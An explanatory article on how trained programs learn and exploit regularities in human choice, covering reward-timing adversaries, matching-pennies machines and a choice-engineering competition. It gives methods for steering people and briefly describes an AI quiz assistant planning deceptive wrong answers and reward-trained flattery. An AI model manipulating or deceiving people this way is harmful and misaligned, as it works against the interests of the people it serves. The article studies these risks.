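# How learned agents exploit weaknesses in human thinking, and how the same ability protects or manipulates people

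## What it means for a machine to exploit a weakness in human thinking

People choose, pay attention and place trust in partly predictable ways. A computer program can learn those patterns from records of behaviour and use them for or against a person's interests. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) had volunteers choose repeatedly between two squares on a screen. Each square carried 25 small rewards, so neither offered more in total. A trained program controlled only when those rewards were available, yet people picked the square it was steering them towards about 70% of the time.

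The feedback was truthful throughout. People tend to return to whatever has recently rewarded them, and the program placed its rewards to take advantage of that tendency. Such a tendency is a *cognitive vulnerability*, a regular feature of human attention, learning or judgement that another party can use to lead a person to a choice that serves that party. A regularity counts as a vulnerability only when someone is in a position to use it, and many are harmless, and often useful, until then.

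### Useful habits, and who controls the inputs

A *cognitive bias* is a systematic departure of human judgement from a stated standard of good reasoning. The gambler's fallacy is the textbook example, and the standard there is probability theory. After three reds in a row at roulette, many people expect black, though earlier spins don't change the odds. One explanation in *‘Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!’*, a study of streaks and betting, is that truly independent events are rare outside casinos, so people treat the wheel as if each red used up part of a limited supply. That reasoning would be correct for cards drawn from a pack without replacement. Once three red cards are gone, 26 of the remaining 49 are black, so black is the better guess.

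A rival who controls where things are hidden can defeat a search rule that usually works. Berries and prey mostly come in clumps, so it pays to keep looking near the last find and to move off after a miss, a rule that psychologists call win-stay, lose-shift. Wilke, Minich and colleagues (2015), in *A Game of Hide and Seek*, had participants hide 50 pictures of dollar bills in a grid of 100 squares for the next participant to find. Participants who gained when the seeker succeeded hid the bills in clumps, while those who gained when the seeker failed scattered them, which made the rule useless. Animals that store food also tend to scatter it. In a bird experiment that Wilke and colleagues cite, 56% of evenly spread food caches survived three days, against 40% of clustered ones. But the human seekers in the competitive version moved equally far after a hit and after a miss, so they had dropped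 the rule.

People also lack the attention to keep every standing arrangement under review, and most of the time the effort would be wasted. Sellers profit from this when subscriptions renew automatically. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) examines payment records for ten large American services in the months when customers switched to a replacement bank card, since a new card usually forces a decision about renewing. Cancellations jumped in those months. The three economists estimate that subscribers make an active choice in only about 18% of ordinary months, and that this inattention raises sellers' revenue by 87% on average. A rival model, in which subscribers notice everything but find cancelling a nuisance, fits the same data and puts the increase at 120%. The records cannot show which explanation is right, but the economists lean towards inattention, on evidence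 they call circumstantial.

A mental shortcut works as long as the environment keeps the structure that the shortcut suits. Someone who controls the environment can keep the cues that trigger the shortcut but remove the structure that made it useful. Sundvall and Dyson (2022), in *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, make a related point about games. They decline to call it irrational to repeat the move that just won, because the habit does no harm against an opponent who plays at random and becomes harmful only when the opponent looks for it.

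It is less clear how common such habits are. Sundvall and Dyson review earlier experiments in which people kept using win-stay, lose-shift even on a simulated slot machine that penalized it. But in their own first experiment, 40 participants played rock, paper, scissors against a computer whose play could not be exploited, and as a group they played close to randomly. An exploiter therefore has to find out where a given person is predictable.

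### The guessing machines of the 1950s

The simplest setting for that search is the game of matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player who chooses by tossing the coin will break even in the long run, whatever the opponent does. But if a player shows heads with probability *p* in some recurring situation, an opponent who knows *p* can guess right with probability max(*p*, 1 − *p*), which is greater than one half unless *p* is exactly one half.

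In practice *p* can lie far from one half. In 1937 an American radio series asked listeners to guess random sequences supposedly sent by telepathy from a Chicago studio, and they did strikingly well. The science writer Poundstone recounts in *You Don't Need ESP to Predict Behavior* how Louis Goodfellow, a psychologist on the programme, worked out why. Listeners favoured well-mixed patterns, and ten of the fifteen transmitted sequences happened to be popular ones. When Goodfellow asked volunteers to make up five coin tosses, 78% of them began with heads, so an opponent who always called heads would have won the first round against 78% of them.

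David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, built a relay machine that picked up such patterns during play, partly for practical reasons. *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956) presents the machine as a step towards computers that adjust to a changing environment, which might suit an industry serving many people with changing wants.

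*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes how the machine chose its moves. It sorted each moment into one of eight situations, according to whether it had won or lost the round before last, whether it had then kept or changed its choice, and whether it had won or lost the last round. For each situation, a counter running from −3 to +3 tracked whether keeping or changing would have won, and the limits on the counter made old evidence fade. If the machine had won the last two times it was in a situation, it followed the counter. If it had won only one of the two, it followed the counter with odds of three to one. If it had lost both, it chose at random, which left the opponent no pattern to exploit.

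Tian, Li and colleagues (2019) report in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* that the program won 5,218 of 9,795 plays. That is only 53%, but luck alone would almost never produce such a margin over so many plays.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a colleague of Hagelbarger's, built a simpler version with about half as many relays. Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) quotes the rule from Shannon's memo. Shannon's machine used the same kind of eight situations, but from the human player's side. If the player had done the same thing the last two times a situation arose, the machine predicted that the player would do it again. Otherwise, it moved at random.

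Under John von Neumann's theory of games, a player should be unpredictable, but the schoolboy in Edgar Allan Poe's story "The Purloined Letter" wins by working out how his opponent thinks. In a memo quoted in LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*, Shannon described the machine's method as closer to the schoolboy's. When the engineers wired the two machines together for several thousand games, the small one won by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues rebuilt both in software and got nearly the same split, an average of 55.8 to 44.2 after 100 plays.

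According to Mother Jones' *How Understanding Randomness Will Give You Mind-Reading Powers* (2014), Shannon was the only person who tried his machine and could beat it. He ran the machine's rule in his head, worked out what it would predict, and did the opposite. Anyone else could at least force a draw by tossing a coin. *Mind Reader*, a student project by Satat, combined 26 predictors, some modelled on the two relay machines. Against a random number generator, its error rate was 50% after 997 turns.

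Newer programs do well against people. Tian and colleagues built one that estimates how many steps of "they will expect me to do this" reasoning a player uses, and revises the estimate after every round. It beat 27 of 30 volunteers.

### From hand-built rules to trained agents

Shannon's *Computers and Automata*, a survey also from 1953, roughly defines a machine as learning if some measure of its success in an environment tends to improve with time. Both relay machines could learn in this sense, but their designers had fixed in advance what they could learn. The machines could distinguish only eight situations, so they might have failed to exploit a player with a longer or stranger habit.

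A *neural network* loosens that restriction. It is a long chain of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers. Training runs examples through the chain and adjusts the numbers until the output comes closer to the desired one. Nobody has to specify which features of a player's history matter, because training adjusts the numbers to use whichever features improve the prediction. The network can still learn only from the information its builders give it.

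To build a program that steers people as well as predicting them, researchers often use *reinforcement learning*, training by trial and error in which the program adjusts its actions to collect more of a numerical *reward*. Shannon's survey already listed the elements of this method: keep what succeeds, drop what fails, and teach by approval and disapproval. This training produces a *policy*, the rule an agent uses to choose its next action based on what it knows at that moment. A program whose policy comes from training, rather than being written by a programmer, is a *learned agent*. Because the policy is usually trained to increase the total reward over a whole session of *t* turns, *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₜ, it can give up some reward early to gain more later.

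The word "reward" has two senses in the experiment with the two squares. The volunteers earned smiley faces worth a cent each. The program placed the smiley faces, and during training it scored a point whenever a simulated person chose the target square. That score was not defined in terms of any bias, so the program could learn to use any regularity in the simulated choices that raised its total.

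### Three routes to exploitation

A designer can write a known bias into a system by hand. *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making*, a Deceptive Design chapter on how commercial design takes advantage of people's judgement, quotes the whistleblower Christopher Wylie as saying that to hack a mind, you identify cognitive biases "and then exploit them". This works only for weaknesses that somebody has already noticed. Automatic renewal may be an example, though Einav and colleagues measured what sellers gain from it, not what they intend.

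An agent can also discover the weakness from data, as happened with the two squares. Dezfouli and colleagues see their program's strategies as implicit generalisations of the traditional biases, but leave the exact relationship to future research. The weakness may have no name and may be recorded only as numbers in a network. The search need not involve people. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, researchers used machine-vision models to design small changes to images, and the changes also swayed human viewers, though far less than they swayed machines.

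Exploitation can also arise as a side effect of training for something else. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to give good answers, so it rewards the program for high user ratings. If users also rate flattery highly, training will strengthen flattery along with accuracy, even though nobody decided to exploit the users' liking for praise. This can happen whenever the reward depends on human judgement and that judgement has a flaw the program can exploit.

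How a system came to exploit a weakness affects where an investigator should look. If a designer wrote the trick in, there is a design decision to find. If an agent discovered the weakness while pursuing a set target, the target is at least on record, since someone chose which square to promote. If the exploitation is a side effect, there may be no incriminating instruction, and then only tests of how the system behaves with people can reveal it.

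### Dual use

A method has *dual use* when it serves both protective and harmful ends. Dezfouli and colleagues included both kinds of goal in one of their experiments, a game of investment and repayment. Using the same basic procedure with different rewards, they trained one program to earn as much as possible from its human partners and another to leave both sides with equal earnings. They also suggest that the method could help people detect and avoid flawed choices. CSIRO (2021), Australia's national science agency and Dezfouli's employer, expressed the same hope when it announced the work, and called for governance to prevent misuse.

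The experiments support only part of that hope. They show that a program can steer people towards a fair result as well as an unfair one, but they did not test whether anyone became better at noticing or resisting the steering.

Manipulation is, roughly, influence that works by bypassing or exploiting weaknesses in a person's reasoning. Whether the same probing methods protect people or manipulate them surely depends partly on the aim. But the aim may not settle the question, because a program that guides people to an even split is still guiding them. It may matter as much who knows about the weakness, and whether the person can use that knowledge. Shannon beat the machine by knowing its rule, but it is far from obvious that most players could have done the same, even with the rule written out in front of them.

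## How an agent learns a person's weak points from recorded choices

Shannon wired in eight situations, but Dezfouli and colleagues trained two neural networks to find the patterns. The *learner model* imitates people by predicting a person's next choice from what that person has done and received so far. The researchers train the *adversary* on the learner model until it can steer the model's choices towards a set target, and only then use it with real people. They call it an adversary even when the target is benign.

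As an algorithm, the method looks like this:

1. Record many people doing a task while nobody is trying to steer them.
2. Train the learner model to predict each recorded choice from what came before it.
3. Freeze the learner model, so that its numbers no longer change.
4. Set a target, such as "picks the left square", and a budget that limits what the adversary may do.
5. Let the adversary play the task against the learner model, over and over, and adjust it to collect more reward.
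6. Put a real person in the learner model's place, and keep the learner model running only to track that person's history.

### Fitting the learner model

The learner model is a *recurrent* network, which carries a summary of the past from one trial to the next. On trial *t* it receives the person's last action *a*ₜ₋₁, the reward for that action *r*ₜ₋₁, and the current observation *o*ₜ, which is what the task now shows on the screen. It combines these with its internal state from the previous trial, *x*ₜ₋₁, to produce a new state *x*ₜ. From *x*ₜ it computes a score for each available action. A *softmax* function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. If the left square scores 1 and the right square scores 0, the probabilities are about 0.73 and 0.27.

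Training adjusts the network to reduce a single number, the loss:

*L*(Θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log πₜⁿ(*a*ₜⁿ)

Here Θ is the set of all adjustable numbers in the network, *n* indexes the recorded people, and *t* indexes each person's trials. The action person *n* took on trial *t* is *a*ₜⁿ, and πₜⁿ(*a*ₜⁿ) is the probability the network gave that action. A choice the network gave a 90% probability adds about 0.1 to the loss, one it gave 50% adds 0.7, and one it gave 10% adds 2.3, so confident mistakes add the most. A network that lowers the loss has learned whatever patterns the recorded people's choices had, sensible or not.

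These networks are tiny by current standards. For the task with the two squares, where the records came from 484 people, the best network had ten units, so *x*ₜ was a list of ten numbers. For the game of investment and repayment, three units were enough. Dezfouli and colleagues chose the size by *cross-validation*. They split the records into ten parts, trained on nine, measured the loss on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been used as the test. They used the same check to decide when to stop training, because a network that trains for too long starts to memorise the individuals in its records.

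The network uses the same set of numbers, Θ, for everyone. It stores what it learns about a particular person in *x*ₜ, which changes as that person's choices and rewards come in. In effect, the method learns from the records how people in general can go wrong, then infers during play which of those patterns fits the person playing.

### Training the adversary

In the second stage, the learner model stands in for the person, and the adversary chooses the inputs it receives. In the task with two squares, the adversary's *state*, the information it acts on, consists of *x*ₜ, the learner model's current probabilities for left and right, the trial number, and the number of rewards already placed on each square. Its action on each trial is to place a reward on neither square, the left one, the right one, or both. The adversary scores a point whenever the learner model picks the target.

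The task software enforces a quota of 25 rewards per square over the 100 trials, whatever the adversary outputs. Once a square has had its 25 rewards, it gets no more. If a square still has ten rewards to come and only ten trials remain, it gets one on every trial. Without the quota the problem would be trivial, because the adversary could always reward the target square and never the other. Each placement affects what the learner model does for the rest of the session, which is why the problem calls for reinforcement learning.

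The researchers used *deep Q-learning*. In each state, a network estimates the total reward the adversary can still expect from each possible action if it plays well afterwards. These estimates are called Q-values. During practice the adversary usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but sometimes (10% of the time in the version that did best against the human-trained model) it tries a random one to look for something better. It stores every step in a large memory and revisits old ones repeatedly. Each time, it moves the old estimate towards the reward that followed plus the best Q-value in the next state. With enough repetition, a reward late in the session raises the estimates for the early moves that made it possible.

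For a longer task of 350 trials, they switched to *actor-critic* training, which uses two networks. The actor assigns a probability to each action, and the critic predicts how much reward is still to come. Training makes the actor more likely to repeat an action in similar states if it turned out better than the critic predicted, and less likely if it turned out worse. A small bonus for spreading out the probabilities helps keep the actor from settling on the same actions too early.

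Giving the adversary a new goal requires only a new reward. In the investment game, the selfish and fair adversaries used the same learner model. The fair adversary received no points before the last round, then lost points in proportion to the gap between the two players' totals.

### Playing against a real person

With a real participant, the learner model follows the participant's choices instead of making its own. After each choice, it uses the choice and the reward that followed to update its state, *x*ₜ. The adversary uses the new state to assign the next rewards before the participant chooses again. The trained weights in both networks stay fixed.

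This is the *closed-loop* form of the method, in which the adversary reacts to what the person has done so far. An *open-loop* adversary follows a schedule that ignores the person's behaviour. Dezfouli and colleagues used one in an attention test in which people press a key for common shapes and hold back for rare ones. It had learned from the learner model's mistakes during training, but in use its only inputs were the trial number and a count of the shapes shown so far, so the participant's responses did not affect it.

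*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019), which introduced the two-squares task, used simulation to estimate how much a schedule gains by reacting to a person's choices. A fixed (open-loop) schedule tuned to an artificial chooser led it to the target on 64% of trials, and a reactive (closed-loop) schedule reached 70%. With an accurate model, the best reactive schedule can't do worse than the best fixed one, because it can ignore what it observes. But a fixed schedule has the practical advantage of needing no access to the person's choices, so it could still influence someone who defeated a reactive one by keeping their behaviour private.

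### What simulation saves, and what it costs

Dezfouli and colleagues consider it unfeasible to train an adversary directly on people, because people respond slowly and the training needs a great many samples. To select the two-squares adversary, they tried 18 combinations of training settings, tested each one at nine points during training, and ran 2,000 simulated sessions for every test. That makes 324,000 sessions for selection alone, which would have cost about $130,000 with human participants at the study's basic fee of 40 cents each. The records from the 484 people already existed, and the trial of the finished adversary required only 157 new volunteers.

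The saving also makes the method worrying. The records come from people whom nobody was trying to steer, so a company with logs of its customers' ordinary choices could presumably train an adversary in private. No customer would see a manipulated screen until the adversary was ready.

However, the adversary learns the weak points of the learner model, which people may not share. The learner model was fitted only to ordinary sessions, so an adversary searching for effective reward sequences can easily take it into situations that hardly ever occur in the records, where its predictions are little better than guesses. This problem is known as *covariate shift*. The search makes it worse, because training favours any sequence that the learner model wrongly predicts will be hard to resist.

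The adversary did worse against people than against the learner model. The volunteers chose the target on about 70% of trials, compared with 76.4% for the model. The researchers suggest that the volunteers may have differed from the people whose choices were recorded.

They had also run the whole procedure on artificial choosers that followed *Q-learning*, in its older and simpler role as a model of how people learn. The formula keeps a value *V* for each option and, after each outcome *r*, moves the chosen option's value part of the way towards *r*: *V* ← *V* + α(*r* − *V*), where α sets the size of the step. The researchers fitted a learner model to records from 1,000 such choosers and trained an adversary on it. The adversary scored 73.8% against the learner model and 73.4% against the formula itself. So the two-stage procedure can lose almost nothing, at least when all the choosers are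 alike and follow a simple rule. The six points lost with people could come from the change of volunteers, from covariate shift, or from variety among people that a ten-unit network misses, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

When the model of the person is plainly wrong, most of the effect disappears. The adversary trained for people reached only 55.2% against a Q-learning chooser, and the one trained for Q-learning reached 58.1% against the human-trained learner model. Dan and Loewenstein found the same in simulations when they tuned the schedules to a rival theory of learning. The fixed schedule fell from 64% to 53% and the reactive one from 70% to 52%. A naive schedule, with all the target's rewards at the start and all the others at the end, reached 55%, better than either.

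Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small partly to limit this problem. They also propose testing the adversary on people, adding the new records to the old ones, retraining, and repeating the process. They conjecture that this will often converge on the desired behaviour, but they didn't try it. Each round would need new volunteers for the adversary to steer, which would remove some of the advantage of learning from recorded choices.

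### Other ways to model the person

Psychologists usually write their models by hand, as with Q-learning, and then fit a few parameters to the data. Such models are easy to understand and need little data, but they can't fit behavior that breaks their assumptions. In *Models that learn how humans learn* (Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues, 2019), 101 participants, two thirds of them patients with unipolar or bipolar depression, pressed one of two buttons to earn snacks. The healthy participants and those with unipolar depression were less likely to repeat a press that had just earned a snack. Standard Q-learning can't reproduce this pattern with any parameter settings, because in that model a reward always makes the same choice more likely next time. A recurrent network reproduced the pattern without anyone building it in. It also predicted the choices of people outside its training data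 better than standard Q-learning, two extended versions of it, and a regression model.

This advantage also appears in games between people. *Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks* (Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi, 2022) used records of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players decide each round whether to cooperate or betray. Given the first round of a nine-round game, a network with two layers of five units predicted the other eight with a mean squared error of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for a standard time-series model.

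*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that an agent that predicts people better can also steer them better. In the experiment, an AI assistant joined quiz teams of three students and planned when to give them wrong answers. To predict how much the students would still rely on it, the assistant used either a hand-built formula for trust or a small neural network. The network predicted better. The formula was less accurate at predicting how much weight the players gave one another than simply assuming equal weights. Both versions of the assistant harmed the teams, and the version with the network posed the greater risk. Better prediction may not explain that difference, because the two versions had different rewards, and the planner looked ahead to the end of the game with the formula but only five rounds ahead with the network.

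A fitted model of choice isn't necessary, however. For a competition on the two-squares task, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, wrote an adaptive rule by hand, based on a hunch about what attracts people. Under this rule, people chose the target 69.8% of the time, about as often as they did with the learned adversary. The advantage of training an agent is that nobody needs to have such a hunch first.

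A computer can also search for the formula. In *Data driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*, LaFollette reports a learning equation, derived from data, that predicted choices better than traditional models in eight of nine published datasets. Such an equation might combine some of the network's accuracy with a form people can read.

*Batch* reinforcement learning trains the adversary directly on a fixed set of records, without a separate model of the person. Each past placement of rewards counts as a move by the adversary, and the person's response counts as the result. Dezfouli and colleagues mention this option but see an advantage in their own approach, which lets them interpret the adversary's policy by running it against the learner model and watching what it does in each situation. Batch learning also suffers from covariate shift, because the records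 contain nothing about sequences that nobody tried. Specialists call the resulting mistakes *extrapolation error*.

### Would a general model of human choice make this cheaper?

A learner model built for the two squares doesn't work for the investment game, so every new task needs new records. A general-purpose model of human choice might remove that need. Binz and colleagues published one, Centaur, in 2025. They took Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, and trained it further on more than 10 million choices from over 160 psychology experiments. According to *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026), Centaur often outperforms models designed for a particular kind of task. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) states that each Centaur prompt contains one participant's complete session. A written transcript would therefore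 take the place of *x*ₜ, and someone training an adversary for a new task might only have to describe the task in words.

A general model can predict people's choices less accurately than one designed for a single kind of problem. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) applied Centaur's training method to a smaller language model to predict how people choose between gambles. Its mean squared error on new problems was 0.0155, which was lower than the 0.0204 of a classic theory of risky choice with neural additions, but higher than the 0.0113 already reached by a network designed for this kind of problem.

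Training an adversary also requires a learner model that can generate realistic sequences of choices, which the usual accuracy scores don't measure. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between predicting a person's next choice, given their real history, and generating a whole session, in which each choice builds on the model's own earlier ones. A model that repeats the last choice can predict well when people seldom switch, but the sessions it generates look nothing like human ones. In the two-stage method, the learner model must predict choices when it follows a real person and generate them when the adversary trains against it.

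Centaur was good at predicting choices but poor at behaving like a person when it played by itself. In one test, an option paid off 80% of the time for 50 trials and 20% of the time after that. Centaur predicted the choices in this task better than plain Llama did, but when it played by itself it switched only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. The choices it predicted came from a formula, which weakens the test somewhat. But Centaur's own play also differed from human data in another task, where people normally explore more when they have more choices ahead of them. An adversary that practised on such a model might learn that a few early rewards will keep a person choosing one option permanently, and then fail with real people.

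A more basic question is which parts of the prompt these models respond to. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) separates the prompt into instructions, stimuli, feedback and the person's earlier choices. The strongest doubt is that the earlier choices already carry everything that matters, so a model could reach its full accuracy while ignoring the rest. Such a model would be useless to an adversary however well it predicted, because an adversary can change only the stimuli and feedback.

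Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, tested part of the idea. They used Centaur in place of human participants in an automated search for theories, but did not train an adversary. Language-model agents proposed theories of how people choose between two products with several ratings each, designed experiments to tell the theories apart, ran them on Centaur, and rewrote the weaker theory. They repeated this for 25 cycles. The two final theories predicted real people's choices in ten experiments with errors of 0.021 and 0.034, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for the two textbook rules the search had started from. The same search with human participants had produced theories with an error of 0.018, but it had used those ten experiments to find them.

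A search on simulated people can evidently find regularities that hold for real ones. But this task was a favourable case because it gave no feedback and its trials were independent, so it did not involve the trial-by-trial learning that a closed-loop adversary exploits. Choosing between theories also demands less of the simulator than an adversary's search does, since the simulator has to be right only where the theories disagree. An adversary looks for extreme inputs, and Jagadish and colleagues expect accuracy to matter more as experiments move away from the simulator's training data.

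Their run took roughly 24 hours on one high-end graphics processor and produced about 120,000 simulated choices. At that rate, the 324,000 sessions of 100 choices used to select the two-squares adversary would take about 6,500 hours. A ten-unit network can do the same work with very little computing. Using Centaur would therefore save money on recruiting people but add much more spending on computing, unless someone used it only to generate a few thousand sessions of a new task and then fitted a small learner model to them. The small model would reproduce Centaur's errors, including switching too rarely. For their own searches, Jagadish and colleagues recommend using simulated participants in the early rounds and human ones once the experiments differ too much from the simulator's training data, which could happen early when searching for an adversary.

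## Steering repeated choices by timing rewards

In the two-squares task, a program can steer people only by timing the rewards. Before each of the 100 choices, it assigns a one-cent reward to one square, both or neither, and it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square in total. Participants don't know about this quota, and they never learn whether the other square would have paid.

Dan and Loewenstein compare the problem to planning a seminar with a different guest lecturer every week. The organiser knows from past years which lecturers are interesting and has to spread them over the year so that students keep attending. With 100 trials and 25 rewards on each side, there are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible fixed schedules, too many to test even in simulation, so a designer needs a theory of how a reward affects the next choice.

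### What a single reward does

Q-learning supplies a simple theory. After each outcome, the chooser updates the value of the square just chosen, *V* ← *V* + α(*r* − *V*), where *r* is 1 for a reward and 0 for none. A softmax rule turns the two values into a probability:

P(target) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(*V*(target) − *V*(other))))

β sets how strongly the values affect the choice. At β = 0 the chooser picks at random, and at a very large β it nearly always takes the square with the higher value. As an illustration, suppose that α = 0.3 and β = 3, and that both squares' values start at zero, so the chooser is equally likely to pick either.

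Suppose the chooser picks the target first and gets a reward. *V*(target) rises to 0.3, *V*(other) stays at 0, and the probability of choosing the target again becomes 1/(1 + e^(−0.9)), or about 71%. If the program now places a reward on the other square, there is a 71% chance that the chooser will pick the target and never see that reward. The program will then have used up one of the 25 rewards it must place on the other square without raising *V*(other). In the remaining 29% of cases, the chooser finds the reward and the two values are equal again.

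Rewarding both squares on that trial works even better. A chooser who stays with the target then finds a second reward, which raises *V*(target) to 0.51 and the probability to 82%, but doesn't see the reward on the other square. Because people learn only from the rewards they find, the unseen reward counts towards the equal quota without raising the other square's value to the chooser.

Each successive reward on the target raises the probability of choosing it by less. Four in a row take the probability from 50% to 71%, 82%, 88% and 91%, so the fourth adds only about three points. A program with 25 rewards to give should therefore space them out once the chooser has settled. The gaps do limited harm at first, because the target's probability can't drop below 50% until the chooser has found a reward on the other square. Until then, unrewarded choices of the target push *V*(target) down towards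 zero but not past it, and *V*(other) stays at zero.

Psychologists call a broader version of this trap the *hot stove effect*. People stop trying an option after a few bad results, so they never find out that it was good. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* uses the same two equations to study choices between a safe option and a risky one. The trap gets worse when α is large, because recent results count for more, and when β is large, because the chooser rarely experiments.

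Showing people what both squares would have paid would probably solve only part of the problem. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* reports an experiment in which an option got better or worse over time. In the second period, people who saw only the payoff of their own choice made the best available choice 44% of the time if the option had improved, compared with 67% if it had worsened. When people saw both payoffs, the gap shrank to 52% against 64%. People were still slow to notice an improvement, which helps anyone who saves the other square's rewards for the end.

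### How the learned adversary played

Dezfouli and colleagues trained an adversary against Q-learning choosers, and it learned a strategy much like the one the arithmetic suggests. In the first half of the session, it gave the target a few rewards and the other square none, which kept the probability of choosing the target at around 70 to 80%. Towards the end, it assigned the other square's rewards when the chooser was more likely to pick the target. It also gave the target more rewards in this period, to offset any the chooser received from the other square.

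The version trained on human records used a different strategy when the researchers ran it against the learner model. In one session, it began with an unbroken run of rewards on the target. Once the simulated person had settled on the target, the adversary began placing the other square's rewards. It also rewarded the target less often, which saved the target's rewards for later and hardly affected the choices. When the simulated person chose the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often.

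In another session, the adversary used a subtler tactic. This simulated person tended to try the other square once, find nothing, and go straight back to the target. The adversary placed a reward on the other square immediately after each such visit, when the person was unlikely to try it again.

These sessions show how the policy worked on a network, but the same moves may not have had the same effect on the 157 volunteers, who chose the target less often than the network did. George, Iyer and colleagues argue in *Attractor Inversion* that adversaries of this kind shift the preference that a person's behaviour tends to settle into, instead of pushing each choice separately.

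The tactics worked poorly when the researchers swapped the two adversaries' opponents, who then chose the target option only 55.2% and 58.1% of the time. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan show in *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* that a trained network made the choices in both tests, in place of new volunteers.

The trick with the single visit suggests one reason for the poor transfer. When a Q-learner tries a square that has never given a reward and again finds nothing, it becomes no more likely to return to the target. If its probability of choosing the target was 71%, it would find 29% of the rewards placed on that square after such visits. Someone with a habit of going straight back to the target would find far fewer. Dezfouli and colleagues did not test which tactics failed, so this is only a plausible explanation. In any case, the adversary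 had learned more than that people like rewards, since Q-learners respond to rewards too.

### A contest between models and hunches

Steering people's choices may not require a trained network or any equations, since salespeople steered customers long before either existed. Dan and Loewenstein announced the Choice Engineering Competition in 2019 to test whether quantitative models help. They distinguish "choice architects", who rely on qualitative principles such as the power of first impressions, from "choice engineers", who use a mathematical model of the chooser to optimise a reward schedule.

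Researchers could enter a static track, with a schedule fixed in advance, or a dynamic track, with a program that reacted to each participant. To help engineers tune their models, the organisers published the choices of people who had already played under various fixed schedules. Dezfouli and colleagues took their 484 training records from the same source.

The organisers recruited 3,521 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and each person played against one entry. The organisers assigned more participants to entries that were doing well so they could compare the leaders more precisely. About 600 people played against the best fixed schedule.

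Two papers from 2025 seem to draw opposite lessons from the competition. In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) conclude that choice engineering was the most successful approach. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that their own program, based on a psychological hunch, beat every other entry.

### The model that won the static track

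The engineers' winning schedule used a model called CATIE, short for Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration. According to Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025), Ori Plonsky and Ido Erev of the Technion, an Israeli university, designed it. Roughly, a person in the model judges an option by its past rewards in similar situations, follows trends, repeats the last choice out of inertia, and sometimes explores.

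People's choices differ from Q-learning in ways that matter to someone designing reward schedules. *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* (2017) found that after a risky option produces a rare win, people are fairly likely to choose it again on the next trial, but least likely on the trial after that. The probability then rises for about 15 trials before falling again. The paper attributes these swings partly to people's search for patterns and partly to a tendency to change course after a surprise.

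In Q-learning, by contrast, a reward's effect on choice is strongest immediately and then fades smoothly. In the worked example, the probability of choosing a target falls from 71% after it gives a reward to 65% after it next gives none. A designer who relies on Q-learning would therefore treat the second trial after a reward as a fairly safe time to place a reward on the other square. But if the wavy pattern also holds in the two-squares task, people are most likely to choose the other square on that trial.

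Dan and Loewenstein's simulations also used CATIE, and schedules built for it barely changed a Q-learner's choices. With real people, Technion UK reports, the CATIE schedule did significantly better than schedules based on Q-learning. People evidently choose more like CATIE than like a Q-learner, at least in this task. Dan and colleagues propose such contests as a general way to compare theories of choice. The contests have the advantage of testing theories on new sequences of rewards, but a good theory could still lose if its supporters searched badly among the 6 × 10⁴⁶ schedules.

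Shani-Narkiss and colleagues entered two nearly identical versions of their program and report that they averaged 70.4% and 69.2%. The first beat the best fixed schedule, CATIE, by 3 to 8 points, and the second beat it by 2 to 7 (95% confidence intervals). That puts the CATIE schedule's winning score at about 65%.

### The rule that won the dynamic track

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues called their program RaCaS, for Regularity as Carrot and Stick. *Behind RaCaS*, the team's own account of the competition, traces the idea to colleagues who tested earlier schedules and kept saying they had worked out the logic. The designers began to suspect that the feeling of having found a pattern was attractive in itself.

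RaCaS rewards choices of the target in a pattern for people to find. It starts by rewarding every second choice, then every third from trial 12, every fourth from trial 26, and every fifth from trial 41. It returns to every fourth choice from trial 61 and every third from trial 81. Choosing the other square interrupts the sequence, which resumes only after the participant returns to the target. If ten choices in a row go unrewarded, the program restarts with an easier pattern.

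Until the final trials, RaCaS places a reward on the other square only when the target has one too. On those trials, someone following the pattern expects a reward on the target, so they have little reason to switch. RaCaS places whatever remains of the other square's 25 rewards in the final trials.

Across both versions, 262 people chose the target 69.8% of the time on average. The reported effect size implies a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points between people. If individual rates were roughly bell-shaped, about one person in eight chose the target less than half the time.

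It is less clear whether regularity itself caused the preference for the target. People might like being able to predict, or like feeling in control, or dislike uncertainty, and Shani-Narkiss and colleagues say they can't distinguish between these explanations from their data. The preference may also have come from concealment. RaCaS hid many of the other square's rewards, and the worked example shows that this alone can produce a preference, even without any liking for patterns. Comparing RaCaS with a program that hid rewards equally well but rewarded the target irregularly would help show whether regularity matters.

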